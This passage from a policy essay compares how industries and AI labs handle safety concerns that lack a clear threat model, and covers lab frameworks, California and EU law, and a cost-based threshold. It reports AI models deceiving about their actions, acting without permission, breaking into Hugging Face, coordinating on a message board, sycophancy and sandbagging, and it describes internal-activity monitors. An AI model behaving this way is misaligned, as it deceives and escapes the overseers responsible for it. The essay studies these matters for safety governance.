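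The best evidence that the cord matters comes from a plant in Fremont, California. General Motors closed it in 1982 after years of poor quality and bad labor relations, and reopened it with Toyota two years later. More than four-fifths of the first workers had worked there before. Under General Motors, the line had kept moving when something went wrong, and faulty cars were repaired at the end. Under Toyota's system, anyone could pull the cord to stop the line, and the plant's quality soon came close to that of Toyota's factories in Japan. Toyota also made many other changes, including to training, job security and the way managers treated people, so the cord alone doesn't explain the improvement.

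The cord alone may do very little. According to an often-repeated comparison from the 2000s, workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled theirs about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled theirs about twice a week. The figures are rough, but car quality can't explain a difference that large. Ford's workers had the same right to pull the cord but apparently didn't trust it.

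### Go-arounds and scripted phrases

A pilot who doesn't like the look of a landing can go around, which means climbing away to try again or fly somewhere else. Many airlines let either pilot call for a go-around, require the one who is flying to comply, and promise not to punish anyone for it. They also set limits on speed, height and descent rate. An approach outside those limits is unstable, and the crew is supposed to abandon it.

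The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit group that studies aviation accidents, found in a project it finished in 2017 that about 3.5% to 4% of approaches were unstable and that crews broke off the landing and went around in only about 3% of those cases. The rest landed, nearly always safely. Each safe landing probably makes the next unstable approach look more acceptable, much as each shuttle's return made the O-ring problem look more acceptable. Airlines' promise not to punish crews for going around hasn't solved this, perhaps because the pilots who continue do so because they think they can land, not because they fear their employer.

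The foundation found that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous result, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits, partly because pilots rarely perform the maneuver. Stopping work in other settings may also be less safe than it seems if people rarely practice it.

Airlines have also tried to fix the way junior pilots speak. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 serious accidents involving crew mistakes and found that in 31 of them someone had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's error. The psychologists Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu asked pilots what they would say to a colleague who was flying into danger. Captains tended to give orders, while first officers tended to hint.

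In January 1990, the crew of Avianca flight 52 ran short of fuel after long delays near New York. They told controllers that they were running out but never declared an emergency. Controllers treated the flight much like any other, and it crashed with empty tanks, killing 73 people. The safety board thought the lack of standard, well-understood terms for low fuel contributed to the crash. If the crew had said "emergency", the controllers would have had to give them priority without judging how bad the situation was.

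Flight crew training teaches set phrases for raising concerns. One version, which hospitals have adopted, escalates from "I'm concerned" to "I'm uncomfortable" to "this is a safety issue". A first officer can say "I'm uncomfortable" without knowing what is wrong, and a captain with the same training will recognize it as a warning.

There is less evidence that the phrases work by themselves. In a randomized experiment published in 2016, Daniel Raemer and colleagues gave practicing anesthesiologists a workshop on challenging a colleague. In a simulated operation afterwards, those anesthesiologists spoke up no more than others who hadn't yet taken the workshop. A phrase probably helps most when the listener is required to act on it, as a controller is on hearing "emergency."

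### SUBSAFE and the Nimrod safety case

Under SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, a submarine can't get its certificate until the people who built or repaired it have shown that it is safe, so nobody has to object for the certificate to be withheld.

The Navy created the program after the submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. A pipe joint in the engine room had probably failed and let in seawater. During the submarine's last overhaul, the shipyard had tested 145 of its brazed joints with ultrasound and found about 14% below standard. But the shipyard left most of the other joints untested, and the Navy sent the submarine to sea.

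Under SUBSAFE, that result would have kept Thresher in the yard. The program covers the parts that keep water out of the hull and the systems that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. For each one, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning facts from observations, measurements or tests that somebody else can verify. A missing record counts against the submarine even if everyone believes the part is sound. Only a separate technical authority can waive a technical requirement, not the manager responsible for cost and schedule.

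Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Submarines also improved in other ways, but few safety programs have as good a record.

The evidence can still be false. A metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty in 2021 to faking strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines over three decades. She said she did it partly because she thought it was stupid to require a test at such a low temperature.

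SUBSAFE helps someone with a vague worry only indirectly. The worry doesn't count as objective quality evidence, but the person can ask to see the record for whatever seems wrong. If OpenAI had applied this method to its own rule against sycophancy, a tester who disliked GPT-4o's tone could have asked for evidence that the model followed the rule, and there was none. The method fails when no written requirement covers the problem.

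Britain's Ministry of Defence also put the burden of proof on those claiming a system was safe, with much worse results. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire after refueling in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, a document meant to set out the argument and evidence that a system is safe, had been finished the year before.

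Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent review of the accident, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" when it handed the work over, and the customer did not notice. Nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

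The Navy's inspectors check whether a particular weld on a particular submarine passed its test, and they can find that it didn't. The Nimrod team, by contrast, set out to document a conclusion it already believed. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would look for what could go wrong, and keeping them short enough for people to read.

### Written dissent at NASA and the nuclear regulator

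After the loss of Columbia, NASA made it easier for engineers to take a disagreement to someone with more authority. A team member who disagrees with a decision can accept and support it, or file a formal dissent. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and send the document to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. Engineering and safety staff also report through their own chains of command, so a project manager can't simply overrule them.

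The new arrangement had a public test in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam on part of its fuel tank might still come off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. He argued that NASA might lose the shuttle to foam damage but not the crew, who could shelter on the space station. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections and did not appeal, and Discovery flew safely in July.

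The good outcome doesn't show that Griffin was right. But the procedure ensured that, unlike the officials at the top of Challenger's launch chain, he knew about the objection and answered it under his own name.

In 2024 NASA went further and treated the lack of an explanation as a reason not to fly people. Several thrusters had failed as Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station, and engineers could not agree on how the thrusters would behave on the return trip. Managers decided to bring the capsule home empty. It landed without serious trouble, and the astronauts came back on another spacecraft months later.

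The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, has a similar process. An employee who disagrees with an established position can file a differing professional opinion. A panel of people who weren't involved examines it, including one member chosen from a list the employee provides. A senior official then decides. In most years, employees file only a handful of these opinions.

Michael Peck, formerly the commission's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed one in 2013. Scientists had discovered an earthquake fault close to the plant, and Peck argued that its reactors should not run until the owner showed that they met the earthquake standards in their license. The panel disagreed, and the commission rejected his appeal in 2014. The process guaranteed Peck a hearing, but the reactors kept running during the review.

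The commission's own default can be just as important. In autumn 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection because they suspected cracks in the nozzles on top of the reactor. Managers let the plant run until February 2002 instead. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that it had informally set an "unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof of a safety problem". Its written rules required reasonable assurance of safety. Managers had reversed the burden of proof without changing those rules, much as Lund said happened at Thiokol.

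### Stop-work authority on Deepwater Horizon

Everyone on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had the right, and officially the duty, to stop work that seemed unsafe. Nobody stopped work on 20 April 2010, and that evening oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 people and starting the largest marine oil spill in US history.

Hours earlier, the crew had tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding. They lowered the pressure inside and watched whether it rose again. It rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch in the drill pipe, and they should have concluded that the well was leaking. Someone suggested that heavy fluid pressing down from above was causing a false reading, which the crew called a bladder effect. They ran the test again on a different pipe, saw no flow, and accepted that result although the pressure in the drill pipe was still 1,400.

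Wyman Wheeler, a supervisor of the rig's drilling crew, had the kind of concern that a right to stop work is for. The national commission that investigated the disaster reported that he was "convinced that something wasn't right" and did not believe the explanations he was hearing. When his shift ended, he was replaced by someone who believed the bladder effect explanation, and the work went on.

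A month before the explosion, consultants surveyed the rig's crew, and 46% thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But fear may not be the main explanation. To use his authority, Wheeler would have had to stop an operation that cost about a million dollars a day and defend the decision to experienced colleagues who had an explanation for the readings when he had none. He had no outside specialist to call who could check the readings while work continued.

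### What separates working rules from nominal ones

All of these employers gave people a right to object, but in several cases hardly anyone used it. Airlines know this because flight recorders capture every unstable approach, and the MERIT researchers knew it because they could compare patients' charts with the record of calls. An employer that counts only stops can't tell whether a low count means that staff saw little danger or that they saw danger and kept going.

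How much a person has to do alone seems to matter a great deal. A Toyota worker only has to pull the cord. Someone else then comes to help, and the line stops automatically if nobody clears the call. A parent who calls a Martha's Rule number gets a review without having to argue for a particular treatment. Wheeler, by contrast, would have had to both make the decision and win the argument.

Some hospitals reduce the burden further by making the call compulsory, so that a nurse who calls isn't accusing a colleague of anything. The review *Emergency critical care* cites earlier research in which the best results came from mature, dedicated teams that staff had to call once a patient met the criteria. Requiring a call for worry is harder, since nobody else can see the worry, but a hospital that used worry scores like the American nurses' could require a call above a certain score.

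It also helps if the person who responds to a concern isn't responsible for the schedule or the original decision. The team that reviews a patient under Martha's Rule didn't choose the original treatment, and the Navy's technical authority isn't responsible for the delivery date. But on Deepwater Horizon, the people who judged the pressure test were also waiting to finish the well.

Requiring written reasons makes a dissent easier to record and harder to ignore, but it excludes anyone who hasn't worked out what is wrong. That matters more when the default is to carry on, as it was at Diablo Canyon, than when the default is to wait for proof of safety.

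### Cheap stops and rare decisions

The rules that let people stop work over a worry without giving reasons mostly come from fields where a stop causes little disruption and everyone soon knows whether something was wrong. Clearing a cord pull takes about a minute, and a go-around usually takes some fuel and perhaps a quarter of an hour. In a Portuguese study, a hospital's emergency team typically spent 35 minutes with a patient. At a plant with 2,000 pulls a week, people have no reason to remember who made a mistaken one, and team leaders get a lot of practice at responding.

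Employers that make rare and expensive decisions, such as launching a shuttle or shutting a reactor, usually want written reasons. The exception in the table is stop-work authority on an oil rig, which lets workers halt very costly work on belief alone, though nobody used it when it mattered most.

An AI lab's launch is more like a shuttle flight than a car on an assembly line. A lab may release only a few major models a year, and a hold can last days or weeks. Everyone will remember who asked for the hold, and the lab may never learn whether it was needed. A lab that simply copied Toyota's cord for its launches would probably end up with a cord more like Ford's.

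But labs also do many smaller things every day, such as running tests, starting and restarting training, and giving more colleagues access to unfinished models. Pausing one of these for an hour often causes little disruption, and an engineer can usually find out the same day whether a strange result was a bug. Staff who had stopped a dozen tests without trouble might find it easier to speak up before a launch, and their managers would have some record of whose worries turned out to be justified. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for its most severe security alerts already works much like the cord, because the activity stops unless someone clears the alert.

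Martha's Rule suits launches better than the cord does, because a second opinion is useful even if people rarely ask for one. The hard part for a lab is finding a second team with no stake in the launch. Intensive care doctors gain nothing when a patient stays on the ward, but many senior people at an AI company own shares in it, and most of them have been waiting for the launch.

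## What AI labs' rules and the law accept as evidence

AI labs have written rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release, and laws in California and the European Union now require the largest labs to have them. Most of these rules start from a list of dangers already described. A lab may act on weak evidence about a listed danger, but a concern about anything else usually has to wait until someone can describe it.

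### The dangers OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals with severe harm, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks an AI capability most closely if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to the harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm.
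- Severe: a plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale above.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

A concern without a threat model fails the first criterion and usually the second, because it is hard to design a test for a harm that nobody can describe. In April 2025 OpenAI judged that three areas met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In general, a model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

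OpenAI put five more areas in a second group, Research Categories, where it thinks severe harm is possible but the risk doesn't yet meet the criteria. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use. For these areas, OpenAI mostly promises to improve its threat models and develop better tests. That is a reasonable way to plan research, but it does little to help a tester whose model is due to launch next week.

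The criteria also exclude some dangers that people can describe. The April 2025 version of the framework dropped persuasion because it did not meet the criteria. That version is dated nine days before OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update. A flattering chatbot probably would not have met the criteria either, since it harms people gradually and the company can withdraw it.

OpenAI's framework gives staff some ways to raise a hunch. When they report a model's test results to the Safety Advisory Group, they must include "any noteworthy observations" that affect how to interpret the results, and the group can order a deeper investigation. If a tester thought that a hacking test had underestimated a model, the group could ask outside experts to look. But the group doesn't have to do so, and it may recommend no further action when the automated tests stay below their thresholds. Any employee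 can also report a violation of the framework or a problem with how OpenAI carries it out, but someone worried about a danger that the framework doesn't cover would have to raise it another way.

Once a model crosses a threshold, its developers have the burden of proof, because the advisory group must be confident that the safeguards are good enough before it recommends release. But the standard of proof is vague. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

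OpenAI is revising these rules. Constantin (2026) reported the plan in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company was still using the framework's existing Critical threshold when it assessed a new model in September.

### The promise to block launches on qualitative signals

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and personality on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. This commitment suits inarticulate concerns much better, because a tester doesn't need to identify a causal pathway and the harm doesn't have to kill thousands of people.

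But OpenAI didn't specify how strong the signals must be. Unease from one tester in ten is a qualitative signal, and so is unease from all ten. If the promise had existed in April 2025, managers could still have launched the GPT-4o update and said they had weighed the testers' remarks and found them too weak.

The most relevant public evidence that OpenAI has kept the promise is its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model was reportedly dishonest about its actions and pushed ahead without permission, which are the kinds of faults the promise covers. But OpenAI could name these faults and may well have measured them, so the case doesn't show that it would stop a launch because of a feeling.

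Outsiders might not hear about it if a lab delayed a model because testers disliked it, since the lab would have little reason to announce this. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how often its testers object to a model and how often it launches the model anyway.

### The 30-minute rule

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule for severe security alerts that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If those systems identify a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research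 teams get an urgent alert. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Suppose that after half an hour the responders think the alert is 90% likely to be false. Before the rule, they might reasonably have let the test continue, as the on-call staff did on 27 June. Now they should pause it, because they haven't conclusively shown that the alert is false. They don't have to explain what the model was trying to do or what harm it might have caused.

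The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a more powerful model, it covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

Employees' concerns do not start the 30-minute clock. In late May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the improvised message board, and even under the new rule that observation alone would not have paused anything. OpenAI has promised clearer rules about when staff should escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. These changes could give employees' concerns a similar effect, depending on the details.

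Like a tester's unease, a detector's first alert can come without an explanation of what could go wrong, because the detector only picks up a pattern in the model's internal activity. OpenAI has a good reason to treat the two differently, since it can run a detector on thousands of past cases to measure its error rate, and few labs could do that for a person. But engineers build detectors to find kinds of misbehavior they already have in mind, such as data theft or unauthorized access, while a person may notice something nobody thought to look for.

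### Dangers that a lab cannot rule out

Labs have sometimes taken precautions before they knew whether a danger was real. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, although it hadn't determined that the model needed them. It had designed these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one Anthropic trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a bioweapon, and the plans of those with access to Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the plans of those with only the internet. Anthropic had clearly ruled out the danger for all its earlier models but decided that it couldn't for Opus 4, and under its policy that was enough to require the safeguards.

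That August, Google DeepMind similarly added precautions while it investigated further, because its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might be close to a critical level of knowledge about such weapons.

OpenAI followed the same reasoning with Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It based this on preliminary test results and expert assessments. OpenAI then paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. The precaution was justified, though one case can't show how often such precautions are unnecessary.

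These decisions put the burden of proof on the developers, and experts' judgement counted as evidence. But in each case the lab had already described the danger, chosen a threshold and built tests for it, and was unsure only how close the model was to that threshold. If a tester had felt that something was wrong with Opus 4 that was unrelated to weapons or the other listed dangers, Anthropic would have had no threshold for it, and so nothing to rule out.

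A lab can't extend this approach to every possible danger, because nobody can rule out a danger that nobody has described. A lab that had to do so before each launch would never release anything.

It also helped that the precautions were much less disruptive than cancelling a model. Anthropic still released Opus 4 with its new safeguards, and OpenAI could continue the work with Astra that met its security requirements.

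### Staff surveys as evidence of safety

Anthropic has used its employees' opinions as evidence that a model is below a threshold. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the model's benchmark scores were roughly at the level where the company could no longer rule out this ability from benchmarks alone. It therefore relied heavily on a survey of 18 employees, most of them among its heaviest users of Claude for programming. None thought the model could do the whole job.

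These employees probably met Kahneman and Klein's conditions fairly well. They knew the work, had used successive models, and could see quickly when a model failed at a task. But the sample was small. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 18 people at random, finding none who disagreed would be consistent with as many as 15% of its staff disagreeing. They also all worked for a company that wanted to release the model.

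If an employee's impression can help show that a model is safe enough to release, an impression that something is wrong should count too. The Flemish doctors' unease was much better evidence than their lack of unease.

The survey asked about a defined capability, so its answers are easier to interpret than a remark that a model seems off. Anthropic could add an open question asking whether anything else about the model bothers respondents, and publish how many say yes.

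### Anthropic's revised policy

The decision about Opus 4 was made under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. The original version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic published a substantially different version in February 2026. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that critics object to Anthropic dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.

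The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for published Risk Reports, outside reviewers and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary and says the revision is partly meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. A reviewer with good access might ask staff what worries them and write down the answers, which could help an inarticulate concern reach people outside the launch team. But including a concern in a report is a much weaker measure than having a rule that stops the work.

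Since October 2024, Anthropic has also committed to having a process for employees to report possible violations of the policy anonymously. Like OpenAI's equivalent, it works best for someone who can point to a rule the company has broken.

A company can also rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026. Some of the changes may have been improvements, but an employee who relies on a particular clause can't be sure it will still be there at the next launch.

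### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from named capabilities. The lab defines levels at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without added safeguards, and tests models for early signs that they are approaching those levels. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), who introduced the framework's third version, call this "an evidence-based approach to staying ahead of emerging risks".

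According to a summary by ConductAtlas, the lab cannot broadly deploy a model until a designated internal body approves a documented safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as containing a defensible argument that applies only to a particular context of use. The developers have to make the argument, so a critic only has to find a gap in it. A tester uneasy about how a model handles long conversations could ask which part of the safety case covers them.

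That works only if the reviewers are willing to listen. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds the new governance section thin and criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. If the people who approve the safety case also want the launch, they may accept a weak answer to the tester's question. The Nimrod safety case failed in much the same way.

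OpenAI wants to use safety cases for training as well as for launches. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

### California's "specific and substantial danger"

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it protects some employees who report dangers. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They are protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company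 has violated the law.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of model behavior, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

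US courts have interpreted very similar words in the law that protects federal employees. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled in a case brought by Teresa Chambers, a former chief of the US Park Police, that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. On that reading, a danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions doesn't qualify. California's courts may read SB 53 more generously, but if they don't, the law will require details that someone with an inarticulate concern can't supply.

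GPT-4o's testers would probably have had no protection under SB 53. They could not say what the danger was, and the harm they sensed would have reached users one at a time rather than in a single incident. The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include people who judge a chatbot's tone. It probably also excludes contractors and engineers who notice something odd while fixing a server.

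The list of people an employee can report to is also short. It doesn't include journalists or outside research organizations such as METR, although talking with an outside expert may be the best way to work out what is wrong. Tomek Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him was his communication with METR.

If an employee proves that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report, for legitimate reasons. The heavier burden of proof therefore falls on the company, which holds most of the records.

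SB 53 partly accommodates vague concerns. It requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting a danger they believe in good faith exists. Good faith is easier to show than reasonable cause, but the danger must still be specific. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and tell its officers and directors about the reports every quarter.

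Employees can also rely on the lab's duty to follow its published framework. If a lab skips a test that its framework requires, an employee can report the omission without explaining what harm it might cause. A precise public commitment therefore helps people who can't articulate a threat model. OpenAI's promise about qualitative signals is less useful to them because the company made it in a blog post about sycophancy and left the standard vague.

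### European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to things like public health, safety and fundamental rights. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, describes one way to comply. It puts the burden of proof on the companies that follow it, which agree to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty.

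Most of the code still depends on threat models. Companies must identify risks, write scenarios for them and set measurable tiers. But the code also calls for open-ended testing for unexpected behavior, which is roughly what GPT-4o's testers were doing. A company that ignored what these testers noticed would have trouble explaining why it had done the testing.

The code covers some dangers that a lab's own criteria leave out. It requires every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, includes tiers for that risk, even though the Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion. The code's longer list of risks to consider includes risks to public mental health. Ordinary flattery might not count as manipulation, since the code is aimed at deliberate, large-scale distortion of people's beliefs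 or behavior, but a European regulator could still ask what a company had done about flattery.

Europe's whistleblower rules also require less proof than California's. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which was due to cover violations of the AI Act from August 2026, protects people who have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. Its preamble extends this protection to people without positive evidence who raise "reasonable concerns or suspicions", though not to those who pass on unsubstantiated rumors.

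However, the suspicion has to be about a breach of the law. A tester who suspects that a company never properly assessed a risk could qualify, but one who only thinks the model is strange probably could not. American labs also do much of their testing in the United States, where staff may not be able to rely on European law.

### The US federal bill

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but it had not become law by the end of the year. As introduced, it would protect people who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI.

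The bill would help some of the people SB 53 misses, because it would apply across the country, cover contractors, and not require the danger to threaten 50 people in one incident. But it uses the same phrase that the appeals court interpreted in 2008, so it could also exclude a danger whose likelihood and timing nobody can estimate.

Congress has reason to limit protection for vague concerns. If the law protected every expression of unease, a company might struggle to dismiss an underperforming employee who had once said that a model felt wrong. One solution would be to protect vague concerns only when employees raise them inside the company. That would cover someone who tells a manager "something is off", without protecting anyone who publishes confidential information because of a feeling.

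Stronger protection from punishment would not require a lab to delay a launch. Nobody appears to have punished GPT-4o's testers for their concerns, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

### Limits that need no threat model

Two proposals from November 2026 would slow AI development without anyone having to describe a particular danger. Under one, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, labs would agree on limits for their most powerful models based on perplexity and other measurements, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. If a model always gave the correct next piece a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10.

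Labs would promise not to go past a limit until they understood what their models were doing and had better tools for monitoring them. They would also agree on common tests and on ways to check each other's safety claims. A lab whose model reached the agreed score would have to stop, even if none of its employees had a concern. To continue, its developers would have to show that they understood the model well enough.

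Pachocki did not propose a level or a start date for the first limit. OpenAI did publish its own models' scores for the first time. Stanciuc reports that the scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. (Perplexity as normally defined can't be lower than 1, so these figures must be on a different scale, such as a logarithmic one.) Labs would need to agree on the scale, and also on the text they use, because a model scores better on text it saw in training.

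A more serious problem is that perplexity mostly measures what a model learns from its initial training on large amounts of text, and later training can change its behavior a great deal. OpenAI attributes the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update and much of the misbehavior in the Hugging Face incident to later training. A limit based on perplexity alone probably would not have prevented either, which may be why Pachocki also wants other measurements.

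In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlines legislation that might require a lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, but not a general pause.

A wait of two or three months would give testers time to turn unease into something others could check. A lab could take them through particular conversations with the model, much as researchers took the neonatal nurses through past cases. But a waiting period doesn't by itself change who has the burden of proof. If nobody has found a mechanism by the time the wait ends, the lab can carry on. The wait would also apply only to using a model for AI development, so a lab might still release a flattering chatbot to the public on the first day.

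David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that established companies shape regulation to suit themselves, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The criticism has some merit because a rich company can withstand a three-month wait more easily than a small one, but the wait would apply only to much stronger models, which few small companies build. Regulators would also have to define "much stronger", and labs might respond by making several smaller improvements to avoid the wait.

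Like Wei Dai's argument for general caution, both proposals treat all models above a certain level alike, so neither gives special weight to a tester's objection to a particular version.

| Rule or proposal | What triggers it | Can a concern without a threat model trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Signs that a model has reached a capability threshold | No, though senior staff may order more tests |
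| OpenAI's promise of May 2025 | Qualitative signals of bad behavior | Yes, but OpenAI set no standard |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | A severe automated alert | No, if it comes from an employee |
| Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4 | A listed danger that the lab couldn't rule out | No, because the lab must already have described the danger |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A model approaching a critical capability level | No, but it may expose a gap in a safety case |
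| California's SB 53 | Reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger, or a violation | Only if the employee can point to a violation |
| EU Code of Practice | A systemic risk that the company can't show is acceptable | Possibly, through open-ended testing |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Reasonable suspicion of a breach of the law | Only if the suspicion is about a breach |
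| US federal bill, as introduced | A report of a violation, a security weakness or a poor response to a substantial and specific danger | Only if it concerns a violation or a security weakness |
| Pachocki's limits (proposed) | A model's perplexity and other scores | The limit applies without any concern |
| Amodei's waiting period (proposed) | A much stronger model | The wait applies without any concern |

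## A standard of evidence that rises with the cost of the response

A tester's unease might justify delaying a launch by two days but fall far short of justifying cancelling the model. Most of these rules miss this difference because they treat a concern as either strong enough to act on or too weak. A lab can estimate how much evidence each response needs, based on what the lab would lose by choosing that response and how much harm it is likely to prevent.

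### The formula

Suppose a lab is deciding whether to hold a launch while someone looks for a defect. Let *p* be the probability that the model has a serious defect, given everything the lab knows, including the tester's concern. Let *C* be the cost of the hold, *d* the probability that the hold catches the defect if there is one, and *L* the loss avoided by catching it, minus the cost of fixing it.

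The lab pays *C* whether or not there is a defect. The hold averts *L* only if the model has a defect and the hold catches it, so on average it averts *p* × *d* × *L*. It is worth the cost when that product is greater than *C*, or in other words when

*p* > *C* / (*dL*)

The probability needed to justify a response therefore rises with the response's downsides and falls with the severity of the possible harm. The formula also shows why a lab that holds a launch should investigate rather than wait to see if anything turns up. If nobody investigates, *d* is close to zero, and almost no evidence could justify the hold.

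Weather forecasters have long used a simpler version, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to a 1922 paper by Ångström. If ice on a road would cost someone *L*, and protection that always works costs *C*, they should pay for the protection when the probability of ice is above *C*/*L*.

*The threshold model revisited* describes a medical version of this threshold, developed by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. It is the probability of disease at which treating a patient is exactly as good as not treating them. If *H* is the harm of treating someone who is healthy and *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill, that probability is *H*/(*H* + *B*). For a launch, *H* is the cost of a needless hold, *C*, and *B* is *dL* − *C*, because the lab incurs *C* even when the hold works. Substituting these gives *C*/(*dL*) again.

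Doctors want much more evidence before giving some treatments than others. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it isn't very likely. Before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, the same doctor would want to be almost certain it was cancer.

### A worked example

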